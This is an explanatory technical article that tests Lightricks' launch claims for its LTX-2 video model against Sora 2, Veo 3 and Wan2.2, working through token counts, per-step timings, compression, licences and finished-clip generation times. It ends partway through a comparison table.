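# LTX-2 compared with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan2.2: speed, clip length and quality

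## The four models and what Lightricks claimed

LTX-2 is an AI model that turns a written prompt into a short video with a matching soundtrack. Lightricks, an Israeli company best known for the photo-editing app Facetune, released it with open weights in January 2026. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the model's trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and run it on their own hardware. Lightricks compared LTX-2 with Google's Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Alibaba's Wan2.2. It claimed that LTX-2 was 18 times faster than Wan2.2, could make longer clips than Veo 3 or Sora 2, and was about as popular with viewers as those two.

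Veo 3 and Sora 2 generate sound along with the picture. OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), advertised synchronised dialogue and sound effects. Neither Google nor OpenAI released the weights, so users could only send prompts to the companies' servers through an app, a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Alibaba released Wan2.2's weights for free, but the model's videos are silent.

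| Model | Maker | Release | Sound | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Google | May 2025 | yes | no |
| Wan2.2-A14B | Alibaba | 28 July 2025 | no | yes |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | 30 September 2025 | yes | no |
| LTX-2 | Lightricks | October 2025 (paid service), January 2026 (weights) | yes | yes |

### How a video diffusion model works

All four are diffusion models. A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes it in stages until a clip is left. Engineers train it by blending real videos with noise and adjusting a neural network until it can separate the two.

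A five-second clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels holds about 335 million colour values, too many for the network to process again at every stage. So the network works on a compressed version. One half of a separate component, the variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses the video into a much smaller set of numbers, and the other half turns such a set back into frames. LTX-2 has a second VAE for sound.

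The main network processes the compressed clip as a list of tokens. Each video token represents a small patch of the picture across a few frames. *LTX-2*, the model's technical report (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026), puts each audio token at about 1/25 of a second, so 20 seconds of sound take 500 tokens, and video needs far more. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. In its attention layers every token draws on every other, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the computation in that step. Zeev Farbman, a co-founder of Lightricks, described a model that needs fewer tokens as one of the business's technological bets in Globes' *Lightricks spinoff uses video to train robots* (2026).

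LTX-2 learns to remove noise by a method known as flow matching. In its simplest form, let $x_0$ be a compressed clip from the training data, $\epsilon$ random noise of the same size, and $\sigma$ a noise level between 0 and 1. The blend is

$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

As $\sigma$ rises, the blend moves in a straight line from the clip to the noise, with velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. The network receives the blend, the noise level and a caption, and learns to predict $v$. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise at $\sigma = 1$ and moves back along the predicted line by a small amount $\Delta$:

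$$x_{\sigma-\Delta} = x_\sigma - \Delta\,\hat{v}$$

That is one diffusion step. One step isn't enough because the network starts with only noise and a prompt, and many clips fit any prompt, so its first prediction is close to a blurred average of them. Later steps correct this. A full model may take several dozen steps, while a distilled model, trained to reach a similar result more quickly, may take fewer than ten.

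Most systems also use guidance, which pushes the clip closer to the prompt. In each step the program runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. One pass of the data through the network is a model evaluation, so ordinary guidance doubles the work of a step. HaCohen and colleagues go further and add an evaluation in which the picture takes no account of the sound, or the sound of the picture:

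$$\hat{M}(x,t,m) = M(x,t,m) + s_t\,[M(x,t,m) - M(x,\varnothing,m)] + s_m\,[M(x,t,m) - M(x,t,\varnothing)]$$

Here $x$ is the current compressed video or sound, $t$ is the text, $m$ is the information from the other medium, and $\varnothing$ marks an omitted input. The weights $s_t$ and $s_m$ set how strongly each difference affects the result. For the results in their report, HaCohen and colleagues set $s_t$ to 3 for video and 7 for sound, and $s_m$ to 3 for both. They found that a higher $s_m$ improved the timing between sound and picture. If both weights are zero, the two weighted terms equal zero and the step needs one evaluation instead of three.

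After the last step, the video VAE decodes the compressed result into frames. LTX-2 decodes sound in two operations. The audio VAE produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and another network converts the spectrogram into a stereo waveform. Generation time, the time a user waits for a clip, covers the whole process from reading the prompt to writing the file.

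### The designs of LTX-2 and Wan2.2

Earlier systems with sound often generated the video first and then the audio, or the reverse. HaCohen and colleagues regard both orders as flawed. Lip movements depend on the speech, while echoes and footsteps depend on the room and on who is walking in it, so whichever is generated first lacks information from the other.

LTX-2 therefore generates video and audio together, using a large video stream and a smaller audio stream with the same number of layers. In every layer of each stream, tokens exchange information with each other, then take in the prompt, then take in information from the other stream, and are finally processed separately. The exchange between streams uses positions in time but not positions in the frame, because its purpose is to make the sound of an impact, for example, occur at the moment of impact.

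HaCohen and colleagues give two different sizes for LTX-2. In the abstract, they give the video stream 14 billion parameters and the audio stream 5 billion, and their speed comparison uses the total, 19 billion. In the conclusion, they give the video stream 13 billion and the audio stream 3 billion, for a total of 16 billion. The layers that link the streams might account for part of the gap, but they do not explain it. Lightricks and the press have used the 19 billion figure.

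Neither total includes the component that processes the prompt. Lightricks used Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters, for this and left its weights unchanged. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its representation of a word contains nothing about later words. LTX-2 collects information from all of Gemma's layers and passes it through a smaller network, where each word's representation can draw on the whole prompt. This network also has extra positions, called "thinking tokens", for information that doesn't belong to any single word. HaCohen and colleagues credit this arrangement with more accurate pronunciation.

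LTX-2 produces 1080p video in several stages, which takes more work than one run of diffusion steps at low resolution. It first generates the whole scene at about half a megapixel. An upscaler then enlarges the compressed video, and the main network refines it in overlapping tiles, which the program blends before decoding. HaCohen and colleagues use this procedure to reach 1080p, about two megapixels per frame, without running out of memory.

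According to Wan-AI's *Wan2.2* model card, which Alibaba's team published with the weights, Wan2.2-A14B splits the work between two networks ("experts") of about 14 billion parameters each. The first handles the early diffusion steps, when the clip is mostly noise and the overall layout takes shape. The second works on the details once the noise falls below a set level. Each step uses only 14 billion of the 27 billion total parameters, so it takes about as much computation as a step in an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model. Lightricks lists the model as "Wan 2.2-14B". It makes five-second clips at up to 720p, and the standard command for running it on one graphics processor requires at least 80 gigabytes of memory.

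Alibaba also released a smaller Wan2.2 model, with 5 billion parameters and a VAE that compresses more heavily. Wan-AI says it generates a five-second 720p clip in under nine minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Lightricks did not use this model in its headline comparison.

### From announcement to download

Lightricks announced LTX-2 in October 2025 as a paid service. *Introducing LTX-2*, a post by Johnson on the company's blog, described an API with a fast mode and a higher-quality "Pro" mode, and clips of up to 10 seconds. The post gave two release dates for the weights, late November 2025 in one paragraph and January 2026 in another, while the Lightricks press release gave the date as "later this year".

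Lightricks released the weights on 5 January 2026, according to the licence, along with a distilled version and the code for further training. The technical report followed in the same month. By then the maximum clip length had doubled to 20 seconds. Members of the public who tried or rated LTX-2 during the autumn had used a hosted service and did not control its hardware or settings.

### The launch claims

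Four claims from the technical report concern the comparison with Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Sora 2:

1. LTX-2 is "approximately 18× faster than Wan 2.2". The measure is step time, the seconds needed for one diffusion step, on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. The claim stands in the section on experiments.
2. LTX-2 generates up to 20 seconds of continuous video with synchronised stereo sound, which HaCohen and colleagues set against 12 seconds for Veo 3 and 16 for Sora 2. This too is in the section on experiments.
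3. In Lightricks' internal tests with human viewers, LTX-2 reached preference scores "comparable to leading proprietary models, including Veo 3" and Sora 2. The same passage has LTX-2 well ahead of Ovi, an open-weights model that also makes sound.
4. LTX-2 matches proprietary models "at a fraction of their computational cost and inference time". This is in the abstract, without a figure.

The claim about lower computing requirements also appeared in other versions. In the autumn, Johnson had written of "up to 50% lower compute cost than competing models", without naming them. The January announcement, as it appeared in GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model*, promised substantially lower computing requirements than existing open-source audio-video models. The abstract makes its comparison with closed systems, so either claim could be true without the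 other.

The Decoder's *Lightricks open-sources AI video model LTX-2, challenges Sora and Veo* also changed the speed claim slightly. It gave the measurement per step in the body of the article, but in the key points at the top it described LTX-2 simply as 18 times faster than comparable systems.

Together, the claims imply that users should switch to LTX-2 because it offers what the best closed models offer, in longer clips, for much less time and money. That argument depends on several assumptions. The advantage per diffusion step has to carry over to finished clips, which depends on how many steps each model takes and on the processing before and after them. The 12- and 16-second limits have to be correct and refer to the same kind of clip as LTX-2's 20 seconds. Lightricks' viewers have to judge roughly as other viewers would. The saving over Veo 3 and Sora 2 also needs separate evidence,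 because the 18-fold figure compares LTX-2 with Wan2.2, an open model that isn't part of the preference claim.

### The models in December 2026

Of the four model lines, only LTX-2's still releases its newest model with open weights. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to the amount of computing power Sora used during a general shortage; an OpenAI spokesperson said the research team would go on to simulate the physical world for robotics. The decision must have surprised developers, because OpenAI had expanded the Sora API only twelve days earlier, adding longer clips and other features, as TechInformed noted. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The API closed on 24 September, and OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*,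 a guide kept online for reference, offers developers no one-to-one replacement.

Google still sells access to Veo, but its *Video generation in the Gemini API* recommends a newer model, Gemini Omni Flash, as the default. It keeps Veo 3.1, the successor to Veo 3, for particular jobs such as extending a scene, setting the last frame of a clip, or running older software that depends on Veo.

Lightricks released LTX-2.3 in March 2026 and LTX-2.5 in August, both with open weights. The *LTX-2.5* model card describes a 22-billion-parameter model that can produce several connected shots in one generation, where earlier versions made a single continuous shot. It uses Gemma 4 to process prompts and offers a new diffusion decoder in place of the old VAE's reconstruction stage. The distilled version runs in eight steps without guidance. For the paid service, LTX's *API Changelog* has an entry for 16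 August 2026 headed "LTX-2 removal". Globes reported in August that Lightricks would separate its video-model business from Facetune and its other apps by the end of the year, with Farbman as chief executive of the video-model business, if the Israeli tax authority approved.

Alibaba, unlike Lightricks, has become less open with its video models. It launched Wan3.0 in August 2026 and kept the weights closed. According to The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn*, Wan2.2 was the last flagship video model that Alibaba released openly.

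### Licences and outside testing

Wan2.2 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution by users of any size. Lightricks releases LTX-2 under its own licence. GamesBeat reported that the model was free for academic research and for companies with less than $10 million in annual recurring revenue, which is income that repeats each year, such as subscriptions.

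The full legal text, reproduced on Lightricks' *LTX-2.3* download page, is stricter. It requires a paid licence for any legal entity with at least $10 million in "annual revenues" of any kind, counted across all companies under common control. It has no exemption for academic research, so read literally it would require most universities to get a paid licence, which is presumably not what Lightricks intends. Commercial users may not train other AI models with LTX-2, apart from its own permitted derivatives, and nobody may build a directly competing product on it without a separate licence. Because of restrictions like these, "open weights" is a more accurate term for the release than "open source", which Lightricks uses.

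The licence permits evaluation and does not forbid publishing the results, so users can check the launch claims. Under the licence, they should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, and they run older versions at their own risk. That would include anyone who reruns the January 2026 measurements.

A tester who has a model's weights can choose the processor, set the number of steps and the guidance, and time each stage separately. For example, *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* (Corvoysier, 2026) reports that LTX-2.5 generated a ten-second clip with sound in 22 to 23 seconds on half of a machine with Amazon's Trainium3 chips, not counting the time to load the models.

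Outsiders can measure much less about closed models. A customer of the Sora API submitted a job, which might wait in a queue, and collected the file when it was ready. OpenAI warned that the wait depended on server load as well as on the model and resolution. Customers could time the wait but could not see how many diffusion steps the job took or what hardware it ran on, so no outsider could have compared Sora 2 with LTX-2 in seconds per step. Customers have been unable to generate Sora 2 clips through the API since 24 September 2026, so any new comparison has to rely on clips, ratings and timings collected while the service was running.

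## Speed per diffusion step: where the 18-fold figure comes from

Lightricks got the 18-fold figure by timing a single diffusion step of LTX-2 and of Wan2.2 on an Nvidia H100. Both models worked on 121 frames at 720p.

| Model | Output | Parameters, as Lightricks lists them | Seconds per diffusion step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | video | 14 billion | 22.30 |
| LTX-2 | video and sound | 19 billion | 1.22 |

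The ratio is 18.3. HaCohen and colleagues used a "single-step Euler solver", which is the update rule described in the previous section, and "CFG=1", which turns off classifier-free guidance. Each figure is therefore the time for one model evaluation.

HaCohen and colleagues do not give the number format, the attention software, the number of runs or the exact frame size. The frame size makes a small difference for LTX-2, whose VAE works in blocks of 32 pixels. Since 720 isn't a multiple of 32, the frames were probably 704 or 736 pixels high.

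Timing one evaluation is a sensible way to compare two networks, because it leaves out the number of steps and the guidance, which users can change. But to get from this table to "LTX-2 is 18 times faster than Wan2.2", a reader has to accept four more things:

1. Wan2.2 ran about as fast in the test as it normally runs on an H100.
2. 121 frames from one model are worth as much as 121 frames from the other.
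3. Wan2.2-14B can stand for Wan2.2 as a whole.
4. Both models need about as many evaluations per clip, and the work before and after them takes little time.

The next section, on finished clips, covers the number of evaluations and the other stages. Arithmetic and a few outside measurements explain much of the rest.

### Counting tokens

Most of the gap comes from how heavily each model compresses video. Alibaba's paper on the model family, *Wan* (2025), describes a VAE that shrinks a clip by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each direction of the picture. The network then groups the result two by two, so one token covers four frames of a square 16 pixels wide. The VAE handles the first frame separately and compresses it only in space. A clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels becomes

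$$\left(1+\tfrac{120}{4}\right)\times\tfrac{720}{16}\times\tfrac{1280}{16} = 31\times 45\times 80 = 111{,}600 \text{ tokens}$$

The paper predates Wan2.2, but *ViBe* (2026), a paper on very high-resolution video, gives the same compression factors for Wan2.2's 14-billion-parameter model.

LTX-2 takes its compressed video format from an earlier Lightricks model, which HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2025), in *LTX-Video*, describe. That model's VAE shrinks a clip by a factor of 8 in time and 32 in each direction, and the network does no further grouping. The first frame again gets its own set of tokens. With frames 704 pixels high, the same clip becomes

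$$\left(1+\tfrac{120}{8}\right)\times\tfrac{704}{32}\times\tfrac{1280}{32} = 16\times 22\times 40 = 14{,}080 \text{ tokens}$$

LTX-2 therefore processes about an eighth as many tokens as Wan2.2-A14B for the same frames. In *LTX-Video*, HaCohen and colleagues call this compression "the main enabler" of their model's speed.

An LTX-2 token consists of 128 numbers, though, while a Wan2.2 token consists of 64 (four positions with 16 numbers each). In total, LTX-2 represents the clip with about 1.8 million numbers and Wan2.2-A14B with about 7.1 million. Processing time depends mostly on the number of tokens, because each network first converts its tokens to a fixed internal width.

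### From tokens to operations

If every layer used the same amount of compute per token, an eighth as many tokens would make LTX-2 about eight times faster. The rest of the gap comes from attention, which takes compute proportional to the square of the number of tokens.

A rough count of the operations in one evaluation is

$$C \approx 2PN + 4LdN^2$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $P$ the number of parameters that each token passes through, $L$ the number of layers, and $d$ the network's width, meaning how many numbers it uses internally for one token. In the first term, each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token. The second term covers attention. For every pair of tokens, each layer computes how relevant one is to the other and then adds a weighted share of the one's content to the other, which takes about $4d$ operations.

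The table below applies the formula to the two models in Lightricks' test and to Wan2.2's smaller 5-billion-parameter model, at 121 frames and roughly 720p. All operation counts are estimates.

| | Wan2.2-A14B | LTX-2, video stream | Wan2.2-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video covered by one token | 4 frames, 16 × 16 pixels | 8 frames, 32 × 32 pixels | 4 frames, 32 × 32 pixels |
| Tokens | 111,600 | 14,080 | 27,280 |
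| Parameters per token | 14 billion | 14 billion | 5 billion |
| Layers × width | 40 × 5,120 | 48 × 4,096 | 30 × 3,072 |
| Operations outside attention | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.39 × 10¹⁵ | 0.27 × 10¹⁵ |
| Operations in attention | 10.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.16 × 10¹⁵ | 0.27 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total | 13.3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.55 × 10¹⁵ | 0.55 × 10¹⁵ |

By this count, one evaluation of Wan2.2-A14B takes about 24 times as many operations as one of LTX-2. The ratio is about 65 for attention, which makes up roughly three quarters of Wan2.2's total, and 8 for everything else.

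The three widths and LTX-2's 48 layers are assumptions that fit the published parameter totals. With standard proportions, for instance, 48 layers of width 4,096 hold 12.9 billion parameters, close to the 13 or 14 billion that Lightricks reports for the video stream. *vidax* (Deng, 2026), a paper on running video models on Google's processors, gives 40 layers for the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, which Wan2.2-A14B follows in size.

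A separate check also supports the Wan2.2 width of 5,120. *Where Compute Matters* (Zatsarynna, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-attention accounts for 82% of Wan2.2-A14B's computation at 720p, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, account for 13%. The self-attention figure includes the layers that prepare its inputs and outputs. Counting the same way for a standard 81-frame clip at a width of 5,120 gives the same percentages.

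The estimated ratio of 24 is higher than the measured 18, but running time doesn't depend only on the number of operations. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) timed the smallest Wan2.1 model on an H100 while varying the resolution, the number of frames and the number of steps. A straight-line fit of time against counted operations explained 99.8% of the variation. The model sustained about 46% of the H100's theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. They cite a range of 30% to 63% for large transformers on this processor.

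Lightricks' timings fit that range. Dividing the estimated operations by the measured seconds gives about 600 trillion operations a second for Wan2.2-A14B, or 60% of the peak, and 450 trillion for LTX-2, or 46%. LTX-2 apparently used the processor less efficiently, which would reduce the ratio from 24 in operations to 18 in time. A likely reason is that very long attention calculations keep an H100 busy, while LTX-2 spends more of its time on smaller operations that leave parts of the chip idle.

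The soundtrack adds little to the time per step. At 24 frames a second, 121 frames last about five seconds, or 126 audio tokens. Processing these through a 5-billion-parameter audio stream takes about 1.3 × 10¹² operations, 0.25% of the video stream's total. The layers that link the two streams may need more computation because they also process the video tokens. Even if they put every video token through another 2 billion parameters, the total would rise by only about a tenth.

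More than 99% of LTX-2's tokens pass through its video stream, which is about the same size as the part of Wan2.2 that runs in any one step. The parameter column in Lightricks' table is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests that LTX-2 is faster than Wan2.2 despite being a third larger.

The formula also supports the technical report's statement that the gap widens at higher resolutions and longer durations. For 121 frames, the estimated ratio of operations is about 16 at 480p, 24 at 720p and 34 at 1080p. The 1080p figure has little practical meaning because Wan2.2-A14B supports only 480p and 720p, and LTX-2 reaches 1080p by refining an upscaled clip in tiles.

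### Was 22.30 seconds a fair time for Wan2.2?

Two outside measurements suggest that Lightricks ran the rival model properly in its speed test. Because the company was testing its own product, it had an incentive to run the rival badly, for example with outdated software.

Delavande and colleagues at Hugging Face also timed the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 on an H100. It took 1,875 seconds to make 81 frames at 720p in 50 steps. If guidance doubled the number of evaluations, as it does by default, each evaluation took at most 18.75 seconds. By the formula above, a 121-frame evaluation needs almost twice as many operations as an 81-frame one, so it would have taken them about 37 seconds, considerably longer than Lightricks' 22.30 seconds.

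Zatsarynna and colleagues, at Qualcomm and the University of Bonn, timed Wan2.2's 14-billion-parameter network itself on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. One evaluation of 121 frames at 1280 by 704 took 66.6 seconds. The A100's peak rate for this kind of arithmetic is 312 trillion operations a second, a little under a third of the H100's. Scaling the time by the peak rates, and adding a little for the taller frame, gives about 22 seconds on an H100. The conversion is rough and the close match is partly luck, but it makes it very unlikely that the baseline was handicapped.

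Wan2.2 can run faster than this with further optimization. The *Wan* paper reports a 1.13-fold overall speedup from doing the network's matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, and a further speedup of more than 1.27-fold from 8-bit attention. Zatsarynna and colleagues trained Wan models to use full attention only for the roughly one-fifth of tokens in hard-to-predict parts of the picture, and to limit the rest to attending to their neighbours. In their benchmarks, this made a layer of Wan2.2's 14-billion-parameter network 2.23 times faster, and they project that a whole 50-step run would be up to 2.06 times faster. They tested picture quality on the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 and two Wan2.1 models, but not on the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2.

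Such improvements would narrow the gap, because Wan2.2 spends a much larger share of its time on attention. If attention took no time, LTX-2 would become only about 1.4 times faster by the estimate above, and Wan2.2-A14B more than four times faster. Doubling the speed of Wan2.2 alone would reduce LTX-2's advantage from 18-fold to about ninefold. Lightricks compared the models as people could download them, which is reasonable for a launch claim, but the ratio will shift as the software around each model improves.

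### Frames and seconds

The two models play their frames at different rates. The Decoder gives 16 frames a second for Wan2.2's A14B models, the same rate as the five-second training clips that *Wan* describes. Lightricks' *LTX-Video* paper describes 121 frames as five seconds of video at 24 frames a second. So the 121 frames in the test amount to five seconds of LTX-2 video but 7.6 seconds of Wan2.2 video, which is longer than Wan2.2-A14B normally produces.

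Wan2.2 needs only 81 frames, or 75,600 tokens, for a five-second clip. That halves the estimated number of operations, to 6.8 × 10¹⁵, and would cut the step time from 22.3 seconds to about 11.4, or about nine times LTX-2's 1.22 seconds. If LTX-2 instead matched the length of Wan2.2's original clip, it would need 177 frames for about 7.4 seconds of video. Each step would then take about two seconds, compared with Wan2.2's 22.3, for a ratio of 11.

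Both ways of counting are valid. LTX-2's extra frames make motion smoother, and 24 frames a second is the standard rate for cinema, so someone who needs that rate could fairly count frames. But most people measure clips in seconds, and by that measure the H100 test implies that LTX-2 is about nine to eleven times as fast per step.

No one outside Lightricks appears to have published a repeat of the H100 test with the same two models. The closest comparison is by Deng, of MIT, who timed both on four Google TPU v4 chips. Deng used each model's default settings, so both clips lasted about five seconds.

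| Model | Frames | Resolution | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B | 81 | 1280 × 720 | 123.0 |
| LTX-2.5 | 121 | 1216 × 704 | 7.3 |

The ratio is 17, well above nine. Part of the difference arises because Wan2.1's weights took up so much memory that Deng's program had to move them in and out of the chips during each step. In a separate trial with all the layers kept on the chips, the step time fell to 111.3 seconds and the ratio to 15. Deng also stored Wan2.1's weights at 32-bit precision, following Alibaba's code, and most of LTX-2.5's at 16-bit.

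The difference in step counts raises LTX-2.5's time per step relative to Wan2.1's. Deng calculated this figure by dividing the time for sampling and decoding by the number of steps. LTX-2.5 took 30 steps and Wan2.1 took 50, so LTX-2.5's decoding time was spread over fewer steps. Guidance doubled both models' work.

Deng tested the predecessor of one model and the successor of the other, on different hardware, so these timings can't confirm the figure of 18. But they make it hard to argue that the speed advantage comes only from Lightricks' own set-up. They also suggest that nine may be too low an estimate for five-second clips, at least on some hardware.

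Deng's timings include a clearer example of the effect of compression. HunyuanVideo-1.5, which has 8.3 billion parameters, took 221 seconds per step for 121 frames at 720p. The 13-billion-parameter version of LTX-Video took 5.2 seconds per step for the same number of frames at a slightly lower resolution, so it was more than 40 times faster despite being the larger model. Both ran at 16-bit precision with all their weights on the chips. HunyuanVideo-1.5 compresses video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in both height and width, so its compressed clip has about eight times as many positions as LTX-Video's.

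### Alibaba's own high-compression model

Like Lightricks, Alibaba compressed video more heavily for speed in Wan2.2-5B, which it released on the same day as the larger model. According to Wan-AI, the 5B model's VAE shrinks video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in both height and width, and grouping brings the total to 4 × 32 × 32. Its videos play at 24 frames a second, like LTX-2's, so a 121-frame clip from either model is the same length.

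At 1280 by 704 pixels, those frames become 31 × 22 × 40 = 27,280 tokens, nearly twice as many as in LTX-2. But each token passes through 5 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, and the estimated totals are the same, at about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ operations.

On an A100, Zatsarynna and colleagues timed one evaluation of Wan2.2-5B at about 3.17 seconds, against 66.6 seconds for the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2 model. The smaller model was thus 21 times faster per evaluation, a larger gap than the 18-fold one Lightricks advertised for LTX-2. If the same ratio holds on an H100, Wan2.2-5B would take slightly more than one second per step, and LTX-2, at 1.22 seconds, would not be faster.

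HaCohen and colleagues do not explain why they chose Wan2.2-14B, but there are good reasons for the choice. The two models' video streams are about the same size, so the test shows how much speed heavy compression adds at a similar network size. Wan2.2-14B is also the larger model and the one Alibaba presented as its best, which makes it a suitable comparison because LTX-2's other claims concern quality. Anyone using Wan2.2-14B for its picture quality would want to know how much time LTX-2 could save.

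The launch claim that LTX-2 is "18 times faster than Wan 2.2" is true of the larger Wan2.2 model but probably false of the 5-billion-parameter model, which anyone who cared mainly about speed would have been using.

LTX-2 uses about the same computation per step as Wan2.2-5B, even though its network is almost three times as large and also generates sound. It does this by compressing the video twice as heavily along the time dimension. This is an engineering achievement, but its value depends on whether the larger network makes better video.

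The technical report compares LTX-2 with one close relative of Wan2.2-5B, the open model with sound Ovi, which consists of two 5-billion-parameter streams adapted from Wan2.2-5B. The report states that LTX-2 is faster but gives no timing for Ovi. At the same resolution and length, Ovi's video stream should need about as much computation as Wan2.2-5B, so the difference per evaluation is probably small.

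### What heavy compression costs in detail

A VAE that represents a clip with fewer numbers has to discard more of it, and the decoder must then generate the missing detail. HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge in *LTX-Video* that high compression "inherently limits the representation of fine details". They found the problem worst in frames that combine fast motion with intricate detail, where a VAE trained in the usual way produced visible errors. These errors were often easier to see when the video was playing than in a single frame.

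Lightricks made two main changes to deal with this. During training, a second network normally classifies one picture as real or reconstructed. Lightricks instead gave this network the original and the reconstruction side by side and had it identify the original, which is an easier task and gives the VAE more useful feedback. Lightricks also trained the decoder to remove the last of the noise itself, so that it could create fine texture directly in the finished frames. In an internal survey, viewers strongly preferred clips made with this second change, especially those with a lot of motion, but the paper gives no numbers for the survey.

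The ratio of colour values in the original video to numbers in the compressed version shows how much each VAE discards. It is 48 for Wan2.2-A14B, 64 for Wan2.2-5B and 192 for LTX-Video, whose format LTX-2 uses. So LTX-2 rebuilds the same clip from a quarter as many numbers as Wan2.2-A14B and a third as many as Wan2.2-5B.

It is less clear how much of this a viewer would notice. *KVAE-3.0* (Kirillov, Parkhomenko and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent VAEs by compressing and restoring real 720p videos. The table gives two of the study's measures. PSNR, in decibels, measures how closely the pixels match the original (higher is better). LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person (lower is better).

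| VAE | Compression (time × height × width) | Numbers per position | Overall ratio | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.3-Action | 4 × 32 × 32 | 96 | 128 | 32.79 | 0.181 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 4 × 16 × 16 | 24 | 128 | 32.44 | 0.176 |
| KVAE-3D-3.0 | 4 × 32 × 32 | 128 | 96 | 31.72 | 0.175 |

FLUX.3-Action and MiniMax-H3 have the same overall ratio, but FLUX.3-Action uses a quarter as many positions. Its PSNR is slightly better and its LPIPS slightly worse. Larger blocks therefore need not lose detail, as long as each position holds enough numbers. The overall ratio doesn't determine reconstruction quality either, since KVAE-3D-3.0 discards the least but has the lowest PSNR. Kirillov and colleagues also trained the same type of video generator on KVAE-3D-3.0 and on MiniMax-H3's VAE. Viewers preferred the clips made with KVAE-3D-3.0 on every criterion, despite its larger blocks. Kirillov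 and colleagues developed KVAE-3D-3.0, so they had a stake in the result.

These results make it plausible that LTX-2's blocks of 32 by 32 pixels do little damage by themselves, but the effect of its compression in time is less certain. LTX-2's VAE merges eight frames, while none of the three VAEs merges more than four, and its overall compression ratio is 1.5 times the highest in the table. Merging eight frames should do the most damage in fast motion, where Lightricks also found the most errors. Kirillov and colleagues did not test Lightricks' video VAE, but its weights are public, so anyone could run it on the same test videos.

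## Time and cost of a finished clip

Lightricks measured the time for one model evaluation, but a clip takes anything from a handful to more than a hundred of them, plus some work that the speed test left out. The generation time is roughly

$$T = S \times E \times t + T_{\text{text}} + T_{\text{upscale}} + T_{\text{decode}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of diffusion steps, $E$ is the number of evaluations per step, and $t$ is the time for one evaluation. The other terms are the times taken to process the prompt, upscale and refine the video if the model does so, and decode the result into frames and sound. Loading the model into memory adds time before the first clip, but most published timings exclude it.

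### Three evaluations per step

With guidance on, LTX-2 runs the model three times per step, once with picture and sound kept apart, while the ordinary guidance in Wan2.2 takes two runs. Each LTX-2 run processes both picture and sound, so the soundtrack doesn't need three more. HaCohen and colleagues measured 1.22 seconds per step with guidance off, which takes less computation than the setting they used for their quality results. With full guidance, a step takes about 3.7 seconds on an H100 for LTX-2 and about 44.6 seconds for Wan2.2-A14B, or about 12 times as long.

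HaCohen and colleagues do not give the number of steps. If both models take 40, the main network's work on a 121-frame clip at 720p takes

$$\text{Wan2.2-A14B: } 40\times 2\times 22.30 = 1{,}784 \text{ seconds}$$

$$\text{LTX-2: } 40\times 3\times 1.22 = 146 \text{ seconds}$$

Wan2.2 takes about half an hour to generate the clip, and LTX-2 takes about two and a half minutes. For five seconds of video from each model, Wan2.2 needs only 81 frames, so it takes only about six times as long as LTX-2.

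Users can leave out the third evaluation, which brings the ratio for equal frame counts back to 18 but makes sound and picture somewhat less well synchronized. The sample code that Lightricks published for LTX-2.5 also has a setting for spatiotemporal guidance, which compares the normal prediction with one from a deliberately weakened network. Using it would add a fourth evaluation and lower the ratio to about 9.

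The number of steps can matter just as much. Deng's TPU tests used 30 steps for LTX-2 and 50 for Wan2.2, with two evaluations per step for both. With those settings, the H100 timings give 73 seconds for LTX-2 and 2,230 for Wan2.2, a ratio of about 30. LTX-2's advantage for a finished clip can therefore be well below or well above 18 without any change to either network's speed. A model with a lower default step count isn't necessarily more efficient, because its developers may have accepted a little more error in exchange for a shorter wait.

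### Distilled versions

Distillation reduces the number of evaluations by training a new version of the model to imitate the original. The new version learns to remove as much noise in one step as the original removes in several. The training can use the original's guided predictions as the target, so the new version learns the effect of guidance and needs only one evaluation per step.

The distilled LTX-2, like the distilled LTX-2.5, runs in eight steps without guidance, so it needs 8 model evaluations instead of 120. At 1.22 seconds each, these take just under ten seconds on an H100.

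Wan2.2 users had similar options before Lightricks released LTX-2's weights. LightX2V, an open-source project for faster video generation, had distilled Wan2.2-A14B to four steps without guidance, cutting model evaluations from 80 to 4. In December 2025, a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University released TurboDiffusion, which combines distillation with 8-bit arithmetic and attention that needs less compute. The paper's title claims a speedup of 100 to 200 times on Wan models.

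The table shows how much the choice of versions matters. All times are calculated from Lightricks' H100 measurements at 720p and cover only the main network. The rows for five seconds of video use the estimate of 11.4 seconds for an 81-frame Wan2.2 evaluation.

| Versions | Wan2.2-A14B | LTX-2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both full, 121 frames each | 1,784 s | 146 s | 12 |
| Both full, five seconds of video each | 912 s | 146 s | 6 |
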